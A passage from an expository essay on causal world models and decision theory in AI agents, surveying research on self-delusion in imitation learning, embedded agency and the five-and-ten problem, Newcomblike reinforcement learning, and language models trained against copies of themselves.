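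Nayebi derives a result about memory from this. Suppose a robot stands in one of two corridors that look identical, and turning left will almost certainly take it to the exit from the first but not from the second. If its memory is the same in both, it will make the same bet in both and do badly in at least one. A robot that does well in both must remember something about how it got there.

These bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on an outcome and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. But no such method can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly limited conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents that carry out instructions in ordinary language must have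 partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to what users want.

### What the theorists decide in advance

The theorems give the best reason so far to think that the first part of counterfactual structure, how variables outside the agent depend on one another, is a matter of fact. If two agents respond optimally to the same full range of interventions, the recovery method will almost always find the same causal model in both, whatever their architecture or goals. An agent that got the direction of causation wrong would perform worse after some of the interventions.

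How much this tells us about real systems depends on how we could know that they satisfy the premises. Richens and colleagues warn about a circularity in some research on neural networks. Researchers change a network's internal representation of the world and check whether its behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that assuming the network behaves well under such interventions is practically the same as assuming it already has a causal model.

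The same warning applies to anyone who cites the 2024 theorem as evidence about a particular system. Claiming that a system is robust to every local intervention is as strong as claiming that it has the causal model, and nobody could test all the mixtures. This is less of a problem for the 2025 theorem, because people can measure success at goals without assuming that the agent understands interventions. But the agent must actually succeed. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent merely acts consistently with its own world model, the algorithm recovers that model whether or not it is true.

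The theorists themselves specify what counts as an intervention, which is the second part of counterfactual structure. Richens and Everitt fix the set of variables and exclude changes to it. Nayebi has to assume that the agent's choice of an action a amounts to the intervention do(a).

In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's urn of coloured balls, the direction of causation depends on which moves count as interventions on which colour. Two theorists who classified the moves differently could therefore draw opposite conclusions about that direction from the same agent's bets, even though the agent knows what every move does.

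The theorists also specify the goals, including any baseline. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known, and Richens and colleagues give the agent each goal explicitly. A goal such as avoiding harm may require level 3 knowledge. Nayebi proves that even a perfect set of interventional transition probabilities does not generally provide that knowledge.

These results don't show what an agent holds fixed when it imagines choosing otherwise. In all these settings, the agent's action depends only on its goal, what it has observed and perhaps some randomness of its own, and the environment contains no copies or predictors of the agent. Agents using causal, evidential or functional decision theory therefore calculate the same expected utilities, as they do in most everyday choices. All three could be optimal, and the algorithms would recover the same world model from each.

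Adding a copy makes it unclear what "optimal" means. In the dilemma against a copy that makes the same choice as the agent nine times in ten, cooperating has a regret of 1 point if the examiner holds the copy's choice fixed. If the examiner lets the copy's choice vary with the agent's, defecting has a regret of 0.6 points. Running the game wouldn't settle which calculation is right, because the examiner would first have to decide whether to install each tested policy in one machine or both.

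## Learning to act from records of other agents' choices

The theorems about capable agents apply however an agent acquired its abilities. Many AI systems acquire theirs from records of what people did. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in recorded text or behaviour, and developers can turn it into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts. But an expert's action can be evidence about the world when the same action by the model is not. For example, a driver who brakes on an empty-looking road has probably seen something, but a model that brakes because drivers sometimes do has no new information, so its braking isn't evidence of an obstacle.

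### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize and A the number of the box somebody opens. An expert who knows Θ always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

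Ordinary conditioning works while the model is only watching. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It gives each box a probability of ½ and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the calculation would have given the same probability for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

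The correction is to treat the choice as an intervention. The model chose without access to Θ, so its probability of choosing box 1 was some number q wherever the prize was. Replacing the expert's probabilities (1 and 0) with q gives:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The model should therefore assign probability ½ to finding the prize. It can still learn from the outcome, since a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

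This is close to Ramsey's claim that a deliberating agent's choice is irrelevant to the past. Ramsey gave no argument for the claim, but it is justified here because the model picked at random without seeing the boxes' contents. The correction also assumes that opening a box doesn't cause the prize to appear in it. If it did, the expert's records would look the same, but the model would be right to predict the prize.

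Self-delusion can persist even when results keep contradicting it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose a model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone cuts the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than arm 1, to a third. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other arm. The odds on arm 3 therefore double after a loss.

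In three simulated runs of twenty rounds, the model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated them as interventions tried more arms early on and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three.

### Factual and counterfactual error signals

Ortega and colleagues claim that training can teach a system to make this distinction. Their method needs an expert who knows Θ and is available during training. Each step goes as follows:

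1. The agent assigns probabilities to the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own from them and carries it out.
2. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the agent pays a penalty for having given that action a low probability. This is the counterfactual error signal.
3. The environment responds to the agent's action, and the agent pays a penalty for having given that response a low probability. This is the factual error signal.
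4. The trainer discards the expert's action. Only the agent's action and the response enter the history.

To see why this works, take all the training episodes that share one history. The agent chose its past actions without access to Θ, so those choices carry no evidence about Θ beyond the observations that prompted them. The agent minimises its penalty by matching the average of the expert's actions across these episodes, which is:

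Σ P(expert's action | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations)

The sum runs over the possible values θ of the hidden variable.

Suppose the agent gets a second try at the boxes. In half of the episodes where it opens box 1, it finds a frog. The expert always says "box 2" in those episodes, so the agent learns to switch. From the factual signal, it learns to expect a prize half the time on its first try.

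The trainer can ask the expert, so it doesn't have to work out any level 3 counterfactual, despite the name. The network learns ordinary conditional probabilities from data in which its own choices were independent of the hidden variable, so it doesn't need a special symbol for do(x).

Recorded demonstrations alone can't replace this procedure. If the agent opens box 1 but the expert in the record opened box 2, the record doesn't show what the agent would have found. The trainer can't switch to a record that starts with box 1, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that episode. More records don't help. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that sequence models trained on their own behaviour can eventually recover an informed expert's behaviour, while models trained only on the expert's records "latch" onto misleading features.

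### Further training on the model's own behaviour

A model that can act and see what happens doesn't always need an expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes the delusion in a simple one-step setting. In the new data, the actions no longer depend on the hidden facts, so the model learns the true chance of each result.

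One test of this used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five have a new secret setting each time. The experts in the recorded games know the whole code, so they never flip a switch needlessly. A small model trained on these games learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last few switches, whether or not it had found the code.

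Douglas and colleagues measured delusion as the KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the model's expectation that the lock would open and the true probability. A model that was certain of an outcome with a one in four chance would score 1.386. The model scored 1.3863 after training on the experts and 0.1773 after further training on its own games. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training corrected its expectations far more than it improved its play. The expert records were still useful, because a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

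Douglas and colleagues also describe a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is how well the player will play later. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

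A model that learns from these players and imitates the winners will therefore start with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, though, it always plays two more diamonds and wins, so the predictions it learned from the original players are wrong about its own play. If it retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, its chance of starting with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this sort leads to optimal play in any finite game of this general kind, provided the original players sometimes try every action in every state.

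In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model went first. Douglas and colleagues' measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, though the theory predicts a steady fall only in the limit. They tested small models on simple games and left full-scale language models to later work.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

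A system can still learn a good deal about how to use causes from records alone if the records include experiments and the system can run its own experiments later, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

In the simplest environment, five variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the pattern, and then made the intervention that would maximise a chosen variable. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert. No training episode had variable D influencing variable E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D had the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to maximise E. It scored close to the optimum, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules such as repeating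 whichever intervention had given the highest value.

In a version with ten variables, a cue showed the agent which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

This result is compatible with what Ortega and colleagues proved. The expert here discovers the causal pattern through experiments that appear in the record, so its later choices don't rely on anything hidden from the agent, whereas the expert in the prize-or-frog case knows something the record omits. These agents also don't get around the causal hierarchy theorem, because their training data already contained interventions and they carried out more during the test. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't settle whether one of Dummett's intelligent trees could acquire causal concepts. The agents learned from watching others act, which makes them closer to Woodward's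 second kind of agent.

In a harder environment, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Agents learned much better when they also had to predict sentences explaining each result. In another test, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the data couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same method worked for the other features. The people who wrote the explanations had supplied a causal hypothesis that the agents couldn't have established from the rewards alone.

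Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. The model could handle new cases involving the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with a carefully chosen prompt.

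The causal patterns in these experiments were all small and had no feedback loops, and few interventions were possible. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and that learning by acting is often more effective.

### Evidence from newer models

By 2025, developers were routinely training language models on the models' own attempts at problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that this training may reduce one kind of mistaken inference that models make from their own past output. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also planted wrong totals in the models' earlier answers.

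The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories that contained no errors, but they were no better at coping with errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

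The effect resembles self-delusion but isn't a clear case of it. The dictionary was visible, so the wrong totals weren't misleading evidence about a hidden fact in the task. They could have been evidence about what sort of author was writing, as in the card game. A system's own mistakes can also be genuine evidence that it is unreliable, but that should lead it to take more care rather than make more mistakes.

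Researchers have also returned to the idea of an informed expert teaching an uninformed student. The formula that Ortega and colleagues derived amounts to posterior sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that this goes wrong if the agent makes a new pick at every step. If a prize is behind one of three distant doors, for example, the expert's advice points towards different doors in different episodes, so the student learns to keep changing direction and can search badly even when its beliefs about the prize are exactly right.

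The ASTEROID method gives the student its earlier attempts as context and trains it to imitate the expert's whole route. After one failure, the expert's routes lead to the two remaining doors, and after two failures they all lead to the last one. The student thus learns to search systematically, even though the expert never searches. Across eleven environments, students trained this way earned about twice the reward of competing methods for the same amount of exploration.

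Poddar and colleagues compared one of these students, ASTEROID, with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote short programs to control a simulated robot arm. The robot had to find a peg and insert it in a hole, seeing only through a camera on its wrist. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%. The researchers conclude that frontier models still lack the ability to explore in this way. But Claude succeeded only 65% of the time even when it could see everything, compared with 90% for the expert, so much of the gap may come from how well Claude controls the arm.

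In ASTEROID, the student also can't learn to gather information through actions the expert never takes, as Poddar and colleagues acknowledge. If a sign in the corridor showed where the prize was, an expert who already knew would walk past it, and the student would learn to do the same.

Language models can learn a similar bad habit from a teacher model that has the answer. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a training method in which a model attempts a maths problem and a second copy, which is given the solution, scores each word of the attempt. With the solution available, the second copy gives low scores to words that express hesitation, like "wait" and "maybe". Models that had already learned to reason at length then used such words less and, in one study, did up to 17% worse, but giving the second copy the solution helped models that had not learned to reason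 at length.

According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), such a student can generally do no better than match the teacher's average behaviour across the solutions the teacher might have seen. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the effect of hesitation by training models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. One model's score on a 30-question maths competition fell from 50% to 30%, and three others also got worse. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that such training could make models give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

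### Which actions are the system's own

A recorded action looks the same whether an expert or the system itself produced it. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2015) asks how an agent decides which events to treat as its own actions, and whether it has to learn this. He imagines a visitor from another planet who doesn't know whether the weather controls barometers or barometers control the weather. She sets a barometer to a level that usually goes with sunshine, and it rains. Since rain would have been unlikely if the barometer were in control, she raises her probability that the weather is in control from 1/2 to 2/3. If she forgot she had set the barometer, she would learn nothing, because both hypotheses predict the same correlations. So an agent that mistakes its own action for an observation can miss real evidence as well as create false evidence.

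Two systems could have the same line in their histories, "opened box 1", and correctly draw different conclusions from it because one made the choice at random and the other watched an expert make it. Anyone who knew who had chosen, and what they knew at the time, would agree with both systems. The right conclusion depends on whether the process that produced the action had access to the hidden variable. That is a fact about the world, even though the line doesn't record it, so the difference between the two systems' conclusions doesn't support causal perspectivalism.

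An agent trained with the factual and counterfactual signals doesn't need a label, because every past action in its history is its own and it learns to treat them all as interventions. But if somebody later puts an expert's choice into that history, the agent will ignore the evidence that choice provides. A system that has to handle both cases has much more to learn. Ortega and colleagues calculate that three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol could be either an observation or an intervention.

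Conversational systems have to handle both users' words and their own, since both appear in the same history. Developers usually mark who wrote what, but the marks can be wrong, as they were when Sinha and colleagues planted false totals in the models' answers. A system that couldn't trust the marks would have to infer which words were its own. Ortega argues that an agent can be certain of this only if it has no other hypothesis that would explain where the words came from.

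## Agents that are part of the world they model

A system that knows which actions are its own can also try to predict them. If it succeeds, planning becomes harder, because planning means comparing several actions and the system already knows which one it will take. Taking any of the others is impossible given what it knows. This can happen to any embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the world it models.

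Demski and Garrabrant contrast an embedded agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to images on a screen. An embedded agent has no such function, because its own choice is one more fact about the world it is trying to predict.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose it has somehow worked out from its own source code that it will take the $5. To evaluate the $10, it would need this conditional probability:

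P(outcome | take $10) = P(outcome and take $10) / P(take $10) = 0/0

The result is undefined, so the agent can't compare its options.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse by reaching a definite but absurd answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, the search can find a proof of the sentence S, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

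1. Suppose S is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
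6. S is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof, but checking shorter proofs first does help in this case. An agent that does so, and acts on the first proof it finds about both options, will take the $10. But if the payoff rule is hard to work out, the shortest such proof may be spurious.

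Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do removes the division by zero, but the resulting expectations can still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent with damaged circuits would probably do many other foolish things, so the agent expects going right to be disastrous. Its conditional probabilities may be accurate, but they are a bad reason to keep going left.

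Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then sometimes take the $10 and learn what it is worth. But the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may still hire an agent that steals only as a rare random experiment, so stealing could look profitable, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

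Chris Leong, an AI safety researcher, at first blamed the five-and-ten problem on using a logical "if" instead of a counterfactual one. Another participant in an online forum pointed out that an evidential agent can run into the undefined probability without proving anything, and Leong accepted that the problem was broader than he had realised. He still thinks it is hard only for particular kinds of system.

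An agent that uses Pearl's interventions avoids the problem because do(take $10) has a definite result even if the agent is certain to take the $5. The same participant objected that the agent is then imagining something physically impossible. If a demon would destroy the universe whenever anything broke the laws of physics, this agent would conclude that every action except its actual one would end the world.

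### Leong's circle and Demski's constraint

Leong himself thinks people can justify counterfactuals only by using counterfactuals. Anyone who defends a way of evaluating unchosen actions has to explain why an agent should want it. The natural answer is that the agent would do better with it, which is itself a counterfactual claim. Leong doubts that anyone can even explain what "working well" means without such claims. He regards counterfactuals as a heuristic that ultimately comes from evolution and that people then try to make more consistent.

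Leong applies this to an argument for functional decision theory. In the argument, a designer outside the universe uses causal decision theory to choose a program for an agent inside it, and concludes that the agent should use functional decision theory. This looks self-defeating, because the designer relies on the theory that the agent is supposed to reject. He thinks the argument may still be reasonable as part of a process of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together, since everyone has to start reasoning from somewhere.

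With this kind of circularity, different starting points may each pass their own test. A designer who imagines changing the program in one machine will approve of defecting against a copy, while one who imagines changing it in every machine will approve of cooperating. Some counterfactuals can still be better than others, just as people can discover that some of their memories are false even though they can check them only by relying on other memories.

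Demski leans towards thinking that counterfactuals are subjective, as many Bayesians think probabilities are. Two people can give different probabilities of rain without either being irrational, but neither can coherently give 70% to rain and 70% to no rain. Demski suggests that counterfactuals must similarly be consistent with the agent's evidential predictions. In the simplest case, supposing that you did what you actually did should give you what actually happened. He also compares counterfactuals to utility functions, which he thinks people invented, rather than discovered, while working out how to act.

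The basic case is too weak to solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that takes the $5 and expects to get $5 satisfies it, whatever the agent thinks about the $10. The general requirement is stronger if the agent has some chance of taking each action. An agent that takes the $10 one time in a hundred, and gets $10 whenever it does, can't coherently suppose that it would get nothing by taking the $10.

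But the same requirement seems to support the cosmic-ray agent's fear of the right-hand path. It would also make an agent facing its copy expect the copy's choice to vary with its own, which causal decision theorists reject. Demski says that his account doesn't directly solve problems, and he and Garrabrant write that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how intelligent agents manage to make decisions.

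### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

If coherence leaves several options open, an agent might use experience to choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what ordinary learning algorithms do when outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. One example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so the comparison may favour careful driving. But once people know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes careful driving less attractive.

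The learners in the study are value-based, meaning that they estimate the future reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, while still occasionally trying the others. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. This is because if some other action led to more reward under the current policy, the learner's estimate for that action would eventually become the highest, and the learner would start choosing it.

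A ratifiable policy can be bad. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 points and the closed box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's probability of taking only the closed box and fills that box with the same probability.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
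| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But taking both gives 5 points more in every row of the payoff table, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. A learner that keeps exploring can't converge to the best policy, and if it converges at all, it gets half the reward that the best policy would give.

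A learner that stopped exploring early might get stuck on one-boxing, because it would never find out what the other action earned. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, a learner can't settle on the best policy whether or not it keeps exploring. Let p be the probability of choosing action A over action B. Either action loses 100(p − ½)² points, but A also earns one point. The best policy chooses A with probability 101/200 and averages about 0.5 points. Because A always scores one point more than B, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on choosing A every time, which scores −24. Without exploration, it could also get stuck on B, which scores −25.

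Value-based learning sometimes avoids this failure. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which escaping is worth 10 points, and being caught is worth 5 in Aleppo and nothing in Damascus. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. Learners found it reliably if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

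Other learners never settle on a policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which a standard type of learner almost surely fails to converge to it. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, learners kept cycling between actions.

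Their analysis also covers the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, if the copy draws its choice separately from the same policy. In symmetric games of this kind, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing alone. In the dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. A value-based learner can therefore come to behave like a CDT agent even if nobody programmed it with a decision theory.

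In Newcomb's problem, the learner correctly estimates that taking both boxes yields 5 points more than taking one, whatever its policy. But its average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5 as it moves from one-boxing 90% of the time to 10%, and the algorithm doesn't use that fact. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that score whole policies and generally converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. The same history can therefore lead to either choice, depending on whether the algorithm scores single actions or whole policies.

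This result favours EDT over CDT less than it may seem to. The predictor in this version responds to the policy, so changing the policy changes what is in the closed box. A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the predictor examined it would also choose to one-box. The value-based learner fails because it treats only its individual actions as interventions.

### An agent that already knows about the predictor

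Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that compares policies directly (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, which is likely when an agent models a world larger than itself. When such an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

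In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing and α the predictor's accuracy. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's average reward is:

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The agent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p if α is below 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, for example, always one-boxing averages $9 and always two-boxing averages $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold.

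Aryal and colleagues present this as success "for the correct reason", unlike that of an evidential agent, which one-boxes without accurately modelling the causal structure. But they gave their agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so, as they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. It also didn't need worst-case reasoning, because it wasn't uncertain about the rules. Any agent that maximised the formula above would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can use the right counterfactuals, but doesn't test whether it can find them.

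The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a separate experiment with no predictor. It chose between two slot machines, and in risky worlds the machine that usually gave more points could also take away 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret was 9.6 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent did equally well if it began with the right probability of danger, but its median regret was 609.6 if it began 99% sure that the world was safe. When 99% of worlds were safe, caution put the infra-Bayesian agent at a disadvantage, with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

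Worst-case reasoning can also prevent an agent from learning, by design. In another experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between two machines. The first machine's chance of paying out could be anywhere from 30% to 70% on each round, and the second's anywhere from 40% to 80%. The agent always chose the second, and would have done so however often the first paid, because an adversary could have been making the first look attractive. Its designers regard this as correct behaviour, but it also means that they decided in advance which experiences the agent could learn from.

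### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, start from an agent that doesn't know what its own policy is. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which they call decoupled, has hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. Their embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes both the environment and the agent's own policy. It therefore updates on its own actions as well. After a history h, it predicts the next observation e from an action a as follows:

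P(e | h, a) = Σ P(λ | h, a) × P(e | λ, h, a)

The sum runs over the possible universes λ. The term P(λ | h, a) matters because it makes the action evidence about which universe the agent is in. If the agent thinks another player may share its policy, supposing that it cooperates raises the probability that the other player does too.

A causal agent could have the same hypotheses but skip this step, updating its beliefs about universes only on its observations. Meulemans and colleagues say they chose the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

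An embedded agent treats its own action as evidence about its own policy. This differs from the self-delusion in the prize-and-frog example, where the hypotheses are about an expert's policy. If the embedded agent initially gives the true universe some probability, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth about what it will do and see.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The players care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of future rewards. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having an identical policy and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other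 is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 0.4, and half the policies in the pool (weighted by probability) would always defect against a defector. Both players start by defecting. Each round in which they act alike makes it more probable that they are copies, because independent players would often have acted differently by then. Eventually the probability passes one half, and they cooperate from then on. In general, the players end up cooperating if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the weighted share of policies that would defect forever (here 1/2, which gives a threshold of 1/3).

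Mutual cooperation in this game is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player could gain by changing policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium instead. Each agent's policy must be the best one given its beliefs, which may link the other players' actions to its own, and nothing that actually happens may contradict those beliefs. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games.

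Two agents that are certain to cooperate give defection a probability of zero, so the probability of anything given defection is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. They need some other way to decide what would follow from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues assume that both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise both defect, then let ε approach zero. However small ε becomes, an agent that defects should expect the other to defect too, so cooperating is better.

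But one could instead take the limit with each agent defecting by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other. An agent that defects should then expect the other to cooperate, so defecting is better. As ε shrinks to zero, both versions predict that both agents will cooperate, and they differ only about what would happen if an agent defected, which neither does.

Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium in which all agents evaluate such deviations by a common rule. The rule comes from outside, for example from genetic kinship or a designer who makes an agent play against itself. The researchers avoid calling this equilibrium "objective" because it still requires an assumption about how to evaluate counterfactuals.

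The theory is far from practical systems. Its most general agents are incomputable, and they can predict one another consistently only because they all use the same idealised oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation would probably lack a grain of truth.

### What experience could correct

Even the idealised agents can fail to learn that they are copies. In the same repeated dilemma with α at 0.3, just below the threshold, both players always defect, although they are identical and could each earn twice as much by cooperating. Half the policies in the pool would also have defected forever, so the probability the players assign to being copies rises from 30% towards 46% and never reaches one half, however long they play. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simpler universes should get higher prior probability, and that a universe with two identical agents is simpler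 to describe than one with two different agents. That would justify starting with a higher α, but the agents would not learn it from playing.

Experience can also leave a false causal belief in place. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that suspects its environment copies whatever it does. Playing against an identical agent, it can learn to cooperate, as the embedded agent does, but it does so because it thinks its cooperation causes the other agent's. Changing one agent's move after it had chosen could expose this mistake, since the other agent's move would stay the same. The embedded agent would have no reason to change its behaviour after such a test, because it believed only that the two agents tend to choose alike, not that its move caused the other's.

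Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's method is more natural, because no outside force sets an agent's action, and because an agent that ignored the evidence in its own choices would make worse predictions. A causal decision theorist can reply to the second point that a causal agent can update on its action after taking it. It will then predict the other player's move just as well as the evidential agent, and their predictions will differ only for actions the causal agent doesn't take.

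An agent might try those actions to find out, but it may be too sure that they would lead to disaster. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed, non-random policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Embedded agents may be more easily discouraged from exploring than decoupled ones, because they can also take the mere fact of deviating as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Forced exploration can overcome this, although random actions can also do an agent permanent damage.

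What an agent learns from exploration also depends on how its designers implement it. Suppose two copies of a value-based learner usually cooperate and occasionally defect at random. If each copy has its own random number generator, the other copy will usually cooperate when one defects, so the defector will usually score 3 and learn to defect. If they share a generator and always explore together, both will defect at once, so each will score 1 and learn to cooperate. In both cases, the copies learn accurately what happens when they defect at random, but not what would happen if they defected deliberately.

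## Experiments on the decision reasoning of language models

Language models put their reasoning into words, so researchers can check whether a model that learns to defect against its copies also changes its views about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on single-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory, although the training prompts never mentioned decision theories.

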